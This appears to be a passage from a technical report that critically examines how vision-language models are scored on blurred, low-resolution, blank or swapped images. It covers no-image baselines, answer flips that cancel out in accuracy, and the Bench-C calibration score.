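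All of these results are based on few questions. Most of the ScienceQA-Chemistry percentages are consistent with a set of 94 questions, where a single answer changes the score by more than a percentage point. No whole number of correct answers out of 94 gives Gemini's clean score of 58.0%, so Gemini may have answered a different set. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the most recent models in these comparisons, but their results are among the least trustworthy, so we can conclude little from them about newer models.

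### Low resolution

Clean and degraded accuracy diverge most clearly when images become very small. In *Res-Bench*, presented at the AAAI conference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the images for 1,200 questions to 12 sizes, with the longer side ranging from 1,344 pixels down to 112. Res-Bench is unrelated to R-Bench. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three of the sizes.

| Model | Handling of large images | 1,344 px | 448 px | 112 px | Share kept at 112 px |
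|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native size | 59.9 | 53.2 | 36.2 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 59.5 | 57.1 | 42.0 | 0.71 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Tiles | 58.5 | 50.3 | 36.3 | 0.62 |
| Kimi-VL | Native size | 57.3 | 51.2 | 36.9 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 56.7 | 51.0 | 42.3 | 0.75 |
| InternVL2.5 | Tiles | 55.6 | 53.3 | 40.3 | 0.72 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 53.8 | 51.5 | 42.0 | 0.78 |
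| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed size | 40.4 | 38.0 | 33.3 | 0.82 |

Qwen2.5-VL ranks first in accuracy at 1,344 pixels and seventh at 112, while GPT-4o rises from fifth to first. By this report's calculation, the rank correlation between accuracy at 1,344 pixels and accuracy at lower resolutions falls from 0.81 at 672 pixels to 0.43 at 448, 0.07 at 224 and −0.04 at 112. The correlation between accuracy at 1,344 pixels and the share of that accuracy kept at 112 is −0.90, so the models that were most accurate at 1,344 pixels generally lost the largest share of their accuracy at 112.

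This result differs sharply from OCR-Robust's, partly because seven of the eight models in Res-Bench score within about six points of each other at 1,344 pixels, so modest differences in resistance can reverse their order. The clean scores in OCR-Robust are much further apart. A ranking on clean inputs is more likely to hold on damaged ones when the gaps between models are large and the damage is mild.

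### What the image-processing design explains

Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how a model handles large images. Native-size models process each image at its own resolution, while tile-based models cut a large image into tiles and process them along with a small overview of the whole image. Li and colleagues conclude that native-size processing reaches higher peak scores but is less robust. The averages support this, since the two native-size models lead the three tile-based ones by 2.6 points at 1,344 pixels and trail them by 3.0 at 112.

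However, five models are too few to isolate the cause, since they also differ in their language models and training data. MiniCPM-o 2.6 uses tiles but behaves like the native models: its accuracy is high on large images and falls steeply on small ones.

A padding experiment gives more direct evidence that image processing matters. Li and colleagues placed 448-pixel images inside a larger blank frame, which adds visual tokens but no information. An 896-pixel frame raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.3%. The baseline scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL, which reaches 59.8% on real 896-pixel images. So about a third of the accuracy lost at 448 pixels, compared with 896, came from something other than missing detail, perhaps the small number of tokens. For 224-pixel images, padding raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

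The stability scores in Res-Bench exaggerate the contrast between the designs. Absolute Continuous Error (ACE) adds up every change in accuracy between neighbouring image sizes, counting gains the same as losses. MiniCPM-o's accuracy rises at every step, from 36.3% to 58.5%, and that gain accounts for its entire ACE of 0.222. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst ACE, 0.299, but 0.237 of that is its net gain from the smallest size to the largest. A model can therefore look unstable because it benefits from extra detail.

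The kind of question matters at least as much as the design. In a fit over all the models, accuracy on reading text rises by about 46 points from the smallest size to the largest, while accuracy on general impressions of a scene rises by about 2. A model that keeps 80% of its accuracy on a mixed set of questions may keep almost none of it when reading small print.

### Model size, reasoning and further training

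Larger models are usually more accurate on damaged inputs, but they don't consistently keep a larger share of their clean-input accuracy. The table shows the OCR-Robust results for two model families on charts, tables and geometry.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Share kept in the worst condition | Accuracy in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.7% | 0.56 | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.4% | 0.63 | 31.2% |
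| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.3% | 0.64 | 36.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 51.5% | 0.65 | 33.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.63 | 35.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.5% | 0.74 | 40.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.5% | 0.65 | 40.0% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that size alone does not guarantee robustness, because the 14B InternVL model keeps a larger share of its accuracy in the worst case than the 38B one. But the two models' worst results differ by only three questions, and the 38B model is about 7 points more accurate when averaged over all the damage. The smaller model keeps a larger share almost entirely because it is less accurate on clean inputs to begin with.

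*Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) also reports that larger models don't always outperform smaller ones and that good results on clean images may not carry over to noisy ones. It tests eight captioning models, including BLIP-2, LLaVA and PaliGemma, but they can't be compared under noise because the table lists only one model for each type and strength of noise. Under defocus blur, for instance, the mild result is from PaliGemma, the medium one from SmolVLM2 and the severe one from LLaVA.

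For captioning, the ranking of models on clean images depends on the metric. On the Flickr photographs, BLIP-2 scores best at matching the wording of human captions, while LLaVA scores best at matching their meaning.

Reasoning before answering raises accuracy on both clean and degraded images. OCR-Robust normally prompts models to give only the answer. When Cheng and colleagues instead prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its accuracy on clean images of charts, tables and geometry rose from 49.4% to 76.1%. In the worst condition, its accuracy rose from 31% to 45%, although the share of clean accuracy it kept fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59.

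Cheng and colleagues conclude that such prompting does not reliably improve worst-case robustness. Their conclusion fits the results for the structured material, where the share kept changed little or in different directions. Across both kinds of material, though, the share kept rose in five of the six comparisons, and the largest rise was for Qwen3-VL-8B on documents (0.77 to 0.87).

Further training on images of different sizes may help too. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on spatial reasoning questions at mixed resolutions. Its average accuracy over all tasks and sizes rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, and its relative instability, which is ACE divided by average accuracy, fell from 0.461 to 0.433. Most of that fall comes from the higher accuracy, since ACE hardly changed (0.224 to 0.220). The reported comparison is with the model before this training, so it can't separate the benefit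 of mixed resolutions from that of practising the task. A comparison with the same model trained on the same questions at a single resolution would separate the two.

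## Can a model look resistant because it never used the image?

Damaging an image doesn't lower a model's score if the model wasn't using the image. Suppose a third invented model, C, ignores pictures and answers 500 of the same 1,000 questions correctly from their wording. It gets those 500 right whether the images are sharp, blurred or blank, so its resistance rate, kept-correct rate and worst-case retention are all 1. Correcting for random guessing doesn't change the result, since (50 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25) is also 1. Model C scores higher than Models A and B on all of these measures, although it is the least accurate of the three.

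Few real models ignore images completely. More often, a model answers some questions from the image and others from the text. Damaging the image doesn't change the text-based answers, so they raise the model's resistance rate.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how much of a benchmark score models can get from text. The Stanford team ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with the images or video frames and then without them. The prompts stayed the same, so a model without an image still read that it should answer from the image. Their main measure is a resistance rate in which the induced condition is the loss of the whole image:

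mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

Some of this is luck, because the mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% on them with images and guessed at random without images would have a mirage score of 71%.

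Luck doesn't explain all of it, though. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The table shows these counts as percentages, alongside accuracy on the full benchmarks with images.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 |
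| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 |

All nine scores without images are well above chance, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

Gemini 3 Pro is the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, so its accuracy can drop the most when images are damaged. If blur destroyed every image in MicroVQA and each model fell back to its score without images, GPT-5.1 would have a resistance rate of 0.71 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.47. GPT-5.1 would look more resistant because it gained less from the images.

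These counts conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The claim also fails for the same model on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a different run.

Models can score this well without images for several reasons. The wording of a question may favour one option, some diagnoses are much more common than others, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. To test how well patterns in the questions alone predict the answers, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading VLM they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions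 therefore contain patterns that predict the answers. This doesn't show that the other models use those patterns, since they may not have trained on 100,000 similar questions.

The effect of removing images also depends on where the questions come from. According to *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), removing them sharply lowered scores on questions from the medical journal NEJM but had little effect on questions from JAMA, another medical journal. Models that scored similarly with the images also scored very differently without them.

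### Descriptions of images that were never there

Reading a model's explanation is not a reliable way to catch text-based answers, because models often describe an image they never received. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. They sent models 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, without attaching any image or mentioning that one was missing. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither pointed out the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. On average, every model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

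How often models describe a missing image depends on the prompt and the judge. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Carnegie Mellon University reports a much lower rate from about 11,700 responses by Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models to medical questions. About 18% invented a diagnosis, and the rest declined because there was no image. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57% to 75% across 14 models. Automatic judges may inflate such figures, since both judges in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) overestimated the overall rate compared with human labels. Even at 18%, a detailed description of an image is weak evidence that the model used it.

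### Answers from the rest of the scene

A model can also use the image without using the part that the question is about. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the picture, accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, so the models did rely on it. But randomly deleting three quarters of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3 points.

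Lan and colleagues then took pictures that contained the object and blacked out only its pixels. The models still answered "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases. The black shape may have revealed what the object was, and covering the whole rectangle around it lowered the range to 44% to 84%. In a stricter test, the team used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Some of these answers may be correct if the picture contained a second object of the same kind, but the models probably inferred many of the objects from the surroundings, such as a baseball glove from a baseball field.

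Such inferences are useful when a smudge hides the object. But POPE tests whether a model claims to see things that aren't there, so a high score on damaged images may come from the habit the benchmark is meant to detect.

### A higher score with blank images

In one published case, accuracy even rose slightly without the images. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the images in four mathematical benchmarks with blank ones. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 18.19% to 18.91%, a resistance rate of 1.04. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the diagrams distracted this small model, but the rise is under one point and may just be noise on a test where the model could solve few problems either way.

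The result is also an exception. The same model's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 28.1% on MathVista and by 16 and 25 points on the other two benchmarks. On MathVision, the 7B version lost 5.3 points, and a 3B version further trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers lost 1.9 points.

How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on whether each problem's information is in the text or the image. MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, has versions of its problems with different amounts of information in the text. With blank images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 92% of its accuracy on the versions with the most text (from 54.8% to 50.5%) but only 44% on a version that relies mainly on the diagram (from 45.9% to 20.1%). The model and the damage are the same in both cases, so a resistance rate depends partly on the questions.

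Models can also improve on these benchmarks without learning from images. Reinforcement learning on geometry problems with blank images raised the 3B model's average over the four benchmarks from 39.7% to 42.3%, about half the gain from training with the real diagrams. The 7B model averaged slightly higher after training with randomly mismatched images than with the correct ones (54.2% against 53.5%). A developer could therefore report better visual reasoning scores for a model whose training images contained nothing useful.

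### Subtracting what the text contributes

The simplest remedy is to run the benchmark once more without images and subtract that score, the no-image baseline, from both parts of the resistance rate:

share of the image's contribution kept = (accuracy under damage − no-image accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − no-image accuracy)

This is the chance-corrected rate with the model's measured accuracy without the image in place of random-guessing accuracy. If Model A scores 50% with no image, the image contributes 40 points to its clean accuracy of 90%. When the image is damaged, the model scores 72%, so it keeps (72 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.55 of the image's contribution. Its resistance rate is higher, at 72 ÷ 90 = 0.80, because that rate also counts the accuracy the model has without the image.

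The correction can also change which model looks better. Model B has a resistance rate of 0.90, but if it scores 60% with no image, it keeps only (67.5 − 60) ÷ (75 − 60) = 0.50 of the image's contribution, less than Model A keeps. For Model C, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This is reasonable because Model C doesn't use the image.

Saxena and colleagues use the no-image runs in VLM-RobustBench to define two quantities:

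visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image accuracy

relative corruption error = absolute drop ÷ visual gain

For Model A, the visual gain is 40 points and the relative corruption error is 18 ÷ 40, or 45%, which is the part of the image's contribution that A did not keep. An error of 100% means that the damaged image helps no more than having no image, and a higher value means that it does harm. (This is not the relative corruption error of ImageNet-C.)

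The average visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a drop of the same size removes a much larger share of the gain on MMMU-Pro. Mild glass blur lowers the score by 8.1 points on MMBench, about 17% of what the images contribute there, and by 5.5 points on MMMU-Pro, about 45% of their contribution. The absolute drops alone would make the blur look less damaging on MMMU-Pro.

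### When the image contributes little

Like the chance-corrected rate, this score becomes unstable when its denominator, the visual gain, is small. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean images and loses between 2 and 4 points when the images are damaged, depending on which questions the team sampled.

| No-image accuracy | Visual gain | Share kept after a 2-point drop | Share kept after a 4-point drop |
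|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 points | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 10 points | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 86% | 4 points | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 89% | 1 point | −1.00 | −3.00 |

The same two-point uncertainty hardly matters in the first row, but in the third it means the model could have kept anywhere from half of the image's contribution to none of it, and the last row is meaningless.

Qwen3-VL-4B's results on MMMU-Pro show this problem. Its visual gain is 7.1 points, or about 38 of 532 questions, so each question changes its relative corruption error by more than 2.5 percentage points. Its average error over all 133 damaged settings is −6.8%, which means it scored slightly higher with damaged images than with clean ones. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model hardly relies on images for these questions. The difference in accuracy is about half a point, or fewer than three questions.

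Two of the settings have errors above 100%, which Saxena and colleagues call truly adversarial. But the model's largest drop in any setting is 7.4 points, only 0.3 points more than its visual gain, so an "adversarial" image differs from a useless one by one or two questions. Saxena and colleagues note that every visual gain in their tests is above 7 points, so dividing by it is well defined. The result can still be noisy.

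### Different ways to take the image away

The no-image baseline also depends on the prompt's wording. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images using two prompts. The first didn't mention the missing image, while the second stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the first prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the second in five, and tied in two.

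Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes and uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as if it had an image. That may be right, but the honest prompt also asked for a written reason, so telling the model that the image was missing wasn't the only change. They also tested only one model this way. Whatever the cause, a team that asks for guesses may set the baseline too low and overestimate how much the image helps.

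Replacing the picture with a blank one can give another baseline. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three models made by training it further, including their own, CORAL. Each model answered 400 medical questions with the real image and with a blank one. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gain from the real image in percentage points.

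| Model | Real image | Blank image | No image | Gain over blank | Gain over no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Trained on medical text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| Trained on medical images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the model trained on medical images doesn't rely on the image, since it does almost as well without one. But its gain over a blank image is about the same as the original model's. The original model's score of 34.5% with no image is suspiciously low for a test that includes yes-or-no questions. It may have declined to answer or given no readable option when the image was missing, which would inflate its gain over no image. For the model trained on medical images, a two-point drop would be half of its gain over no image but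 only 16% of its gain over a blank one.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues also tried removing questions instead of subtracting the text's contribution. Their method, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, it removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

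If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones. B-Clean would delete all of those, including questions that nobody could answer without seeing the image, so it would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of these questions don't need an image.

The filter also distorts scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-5.1 got all of the remaining questions wrong without the image, so it will score below chance if it often repeats those answers when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The method is still informative for that comparison, and the ranking of the three models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

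### Swapping in a similar image

Removing the image can't always show whether a model used it for a particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels an answer as mirage-like when the model gives much the same answer with and without the image. But a model that does use the image will also give the same answer both times when the image confirms what the text suggests. Swapping in an image with a different correct answer makes the image and the text disagree, so a model that uses the image should change its answer.

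For each question, Zafar and colleagues swapped the image for the most similar one from the same collections that had a different recorded answer. They measured similarity with the model CLIP. They then scored the vision-language model against the original answer, so a large loss of accuracy suggests that it used the image. Swapping lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. They interpret the difference as a lack of visual grounding in medicine.

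The test probably exaggerates this contrast, partly because the models had little accuracy to lose on the medical questions. In the 400-question test, replacing the image with a blank one lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by only 13 points, so a loss of 6.5 points would be half of what the image contributed.

The second concern is whether swapping the image changes the correct answer. Zafar and colleagues describe a matching method for their training data in which each image's recorded answer is the answer to that image's own question. Suppose the original question is whether a scan shows the chest, and the answer is yes. The method could pick another chest scan whose recorded answer is "no" because its question was about a fracture. The correct answer to the original question would still be yes, so a model that read the new scan correctly would lose no accuracy. Some of the training pairs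 have a similarity of 1.00, so the method may even have matched an image with itself under a different question. This is less of a concern for charts, because a different chart will usually have different numbers.

CORAL was trained on the same kind of pairs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for changing its answer when the image changed. Its accuracy rose by nearly 7 points over the original model, but when the team cut the images into squares and shuffled them, it gave the same answer as before 70% of the time, up from 52%. Zafar and colleagues report this as an unfavourable result. The reward for changing answers may have done little to teach the model to use the image if many of the swapped images had the same correct answer. Lan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by replacing objects, because the edit itself determines the new answer. For medical scans, someone qualified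 would have to check whether the correct answer differs within each pair.

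## What can change in a model's answers while its accuracy stays the same?

Accuracy measures only how often a model ranks the right option first. It stays the same when the model gets one question newly wrong and another newly right, or when the right option stays first by a smaller margin. The kept-correct rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, detects the first change but not the second. Two models can therefore lose the same amount of accuracy on blurred images even though one of them scores its remaining right answers only slightly above the alternatives.

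### Losses and gains that cancel

The clearest figures on how newly wrong and newly right answers cancel out come from text-only language models. Developers often compress these models by storing their numbers at lower precision (quantization), which disturbs the output slightly, as mild image damage does. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers became wrong and 34 others became right.

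This is surprising, because on a four-option question any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's best and second-best options. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama2-70b's margin averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One compression method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

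Suppose such a model starts with 650 of 1,000 questions right. About 33 of those answers become wrong, and about 46 of the originally wrong answers change, of which a third, or 15, would become right by chance. Accuracy falls by less than two points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. The gains offset only part of the losses in this example, but Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third of the changed answers usually become correct.

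VLMs also change many answers when an image is edited in ways that shouldn't matter. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B with edits such as rotation and added text. The model's accuracy on the unedited images was 61.7%. Adding text changed 19.2% of its answers. Across all the edits, the answer changed at least once for 37.6% of images, though that figure rises with the number of edits tried. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that moving an image by a few pixels often changed the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash too.

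A changed answer isn't always worse. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes a method for restoring the answer a model gave to the clean image after mild blur or compression has changed it. If the clean answer was wrong, the method brings back an error even when it works as intended.

### Five sets of probabilities for one question

This example uses the SciFigBench chart again. The question is how many errors IRCoT QA makes on 2WikiMQA, and the options are 14, 12, 20 and 9. Four invented models, P to S, each give 14 a probability of 85% on the clean chart. The table shows how blur affects each model.

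| Chart and model | 14 (correct) | 12 | 20 | 9 | Uncertainty | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all four | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Blurred, P | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Blurred, Q | 34% | 32% | 16% | 18% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Blurred, R | 30% | 40% | 15% | 15% | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Blurred, S | 5% | 90% | 2% | 3% | 0.31 | 0.90 |

The last two columns summarise each row:

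uncertainty = −(sum over the options of p × log₄ p)

confidence gap = 1 − top probability if the answer is right, or the top probability if it is wrong

Uncertainty is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all four are equally likely. The confidence gap is small when the model assigns high probability to the right answer, and large when it assigns high probability to a wrong one.

P and Q both get the question right, so they score the same on accuracy. But P's top answer leads its second choice by 70 percentage points and Q's leads by two, so slightly heavier blur would probably change Q's answer first. R and S are both wrong, but S is more dangerous because a user who sees 90% confidence has no reason to check the answer.

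### How Bench-C selects questions and scores answers

*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bench-C, a benchmark built around such shifts. The starting pool was about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing datasets. On most of them, models gave nearly the same answers however the image was corrupted, so those questions couldn't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. They were either easy or hardly depended on visual detail.

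The team therefore measured each question's discriminative power, or how much predictions for it vary across models and kinds of damage. They also favoured questions that differed from those already chosen, comparing images and wording separately. The first version of Bench-C has 849 questions, about a fifth of the pool, and tests 13 VLMs under 19 kinds of damage at five severities.

For each question, Sui and colleagues compare the option probabilities on the clean and degraded images. They compute the change in uncertainty and the change in calibration error. The uncertainty and confidence gap in the example are simple stand-ins for these quantities. The two changes place each question in one of four groups:

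| | Calibration error falls | Calibration error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty falls | Stable | Overconfident |
| Uncertainty rises | Hesitant | Degraded |

Model S would count as overconfident, and the other three as degraded, although P has hardly changed. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines the two changes into one number, which is negative when the probabilities have become worse overall. Overconfident cases lower it the most. In the published averages for mild damage, calibration error rises in all the lowest-scoring cases, while uncertainty rises in some and falls in others.

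Blur removes evidence, so a model should usually become less sure, and a lower probability for a right answer is not necessarily a fault. For a badly blurred bar, 34% may be a sensible level of confidence. The confidence gap nevertheless penalises Q, which is right, more than R, which is wrong. Calibration can only be measured over many answers. Q's 34% confidence is accurate if about a third of all the answers it gives with that confidence are right.

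Sui and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. The revision keeps the score but emphasizes where the changes occur. The first version already had separate scores for questions the model originally got right and those it got wrong. The revision also tracks each question as the damage gets stronger to see whether a lost or corrected answer persists.

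### Lost support, failure and recovery

The probabilities behind a model's answers can shift a lot even when the answers stay the same. For mPLUG-Owl3 under the heaviest snow, RAS ranged from −0.128 to +0.071 across questions whose answers didn't change. Some of those answers had lost much of their probability and others had gained some, without affecting accuracy.

RAS can also reverse the ranking of two models. Falcon2-VLM does better than mPLUG-Owl3 by change in accuracy but worse by RAS. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy of the 13 models and the lowest RAS, while the much less accurate Emu3-Chat degrades less. Sui and colleagues suggest that stronger models depend on fine detail that blur destroys. Part of the difference may also arise because Emu3-Chat answers only 35% of the clean questions correctly, so it has fewer well-supported right answers to lose.

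Models also differ in how they fail and recover. Most have a negative RAS on questions they originally answered correctly, especially under blur. Falcon2-VLM holds up comparatively well there, while Idefics3-Llama3 is among the weakest. However, Idefics3's RAS is positive throughout on questions it originally answered wrongly. Sui and colleagues attribute this apparent recovery to unstable predictions rather than real improvement.

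They are probably right, because splitting the questions by whether the model got them right on clean inputs automatically creates some of this pattern. An originally wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right, so any random disturbance will correct a few of the wrong answers and spoil a few of the right ones. As with SHALE's kept-correct rates, a repeat run without real damage would show how much of the pattern to expect from the split alone.

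The revision's results on persistence fit the same explanation. When a correction persisted as severity rose, calibration improved for most models, and several also became less uncertain. Temporary corrections often came with no fall in uncertainty, as would happen if a model were switching between two nearly equal options.

### When damage raises accuracy

At the lowest severity, accuracy rose slightly in 28 of Bench-C's 247 combinations of model and damage. The table shows four of them.

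| Model and mild damage | Became right | Became wrong | Net gain | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-VLM, brightness | 40 | 29 | 11 | −0.010 |
| Falcon2-VLM, elastic distortion | 69 | 66 | 3 | −0.043 |
| Emu3-Chat, fog | 35 | 34 | 1 | −0.016 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6, spatter | 23 | 19 | 4 | −0.002 |

Under mild elastic distortion, Falcon2-VLM wrongly answered about 18% of the questions it had originally got right, yet its accuracy rose. Over all 28 cases, 947 answers became right and 851 became wrong. Even the largest gain, of 11 questions, could easily be due to chance. If each changed answer were equally likely to become right or wrong, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 23% of the time in a single case, and it is more likely to occur at least once in 28 cases.

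The RAS is negative in all of these cases, which Sui and colleagues take as a sign that the gains are illusory. The counts of changed answers are better evidence for that conclusion than the score is. In five of the 28 cases, including SAIL-VL with spatter, the RAS was negative even though accuracy rose and both average uncertainty and average calibration error fell. The score may therefore penalise almost any change, so its sign alone can't show that a gain is illusory.

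Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) had described such gains a few months earlier in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, calling it a paradox that models can do better on images that look worse to people. They applied noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to the images in several benchmarks. The next table compares percentage accuracy on clean images with the average over the five kinds of damage (calculated for this report).

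| Model | MathVista (mathematics) | ScienceQA, questions with images | TextVQA (reading text in photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 23.3 → 24.4 | 64.9 → 64.6 | 58.2 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.5 → 28.0 | 71.3 → 71.7 | 63.8 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 → 57.0 | 79.3 → 76.0 | 77.9 → 63.9 |

The gains are small and occur only in the two older LLaVA models, on questions that need reasoning. All three models get worse at reading text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gets worse on everything. Two Phi models also do no better overall on damaged images. Their scores under fog match their clean scores exactly in every category of two benchmarks, so the models probably never received the foggy images, or someone copied the clean results into the wrong rows.

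Xing and colleagues suggest that image damage can help a model focus. They measured how widely LLaVA-v1.5-7B spreads its attention over an image when it answers a question, relative to when it describes the image in general. On ScienceQA, attention generally became more concentrated as the damage increased. But attention can concentrate on the wrong region, and the evidence that it concentrated on the right one is a visual example. The model's accuracy on ScienceQA rose slightly with noise and blur, fell with snow and fog, and was 0.3 points lower on average.

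Xing and colleagues' other evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate layers into predicted words. For a picture of a germinating plant, the lens decoded one visual token as "plants" when the image was noisy and as irrelevant words when it was clean. This is one token in one image, and they acknowledge that the technique doesn't directly measure visual understanding.

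Unstable answers explain the pattern with fewer assumptions. Suppose damage makes a model pick a different option at random on 10% of 1,000 four-option questions. A model with 250 right answers loses 25 and gains 25, because a third of its 75 changed wrong answers become correct. A model with 600 right answers loses 60 and gains only about 13. Random changes therefore lower a weak model's accuracy much less, and chance can turn a net change near zero into a small gain.

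An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding several random noise patterns of the same strength to each image. If noise removes a distraction, mostly the same questions should improve each time, whereas if it only changes the choice between nearly tied answers, the questions that improve should differ from one pattern to the next.

Xing and colleagues also propose a remedy that slightly blurs or sharpens each image and adjusts the first layers of the vision encoder while the model is in use. It raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's MathVista score from 23.3% to 24.4%. Because the adjustment rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right, it could also raise the model's confidence in wrong answers. Their accuracy results don't show whether this happens.

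### What option probabilities can't show

A score like RAS needs the probability of every option, which providers of closed models often withhold. Asking a model to state its confidence is a poor substitute. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models mostly stated a confidence between 80 and 100. A study of two small VLMs on degraded images has its main finding in its title, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026).

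Measuring stability avoids this problem because it requires only the model's answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models are far more likely to be right on questions where small changes to the image or wording leave the answer unchanged. The stability of small open models also helped to predict which questions much larger closed models would get right. Some of the link between stability and accuracy must come from easy questions, which most models answer correctly and consistently.

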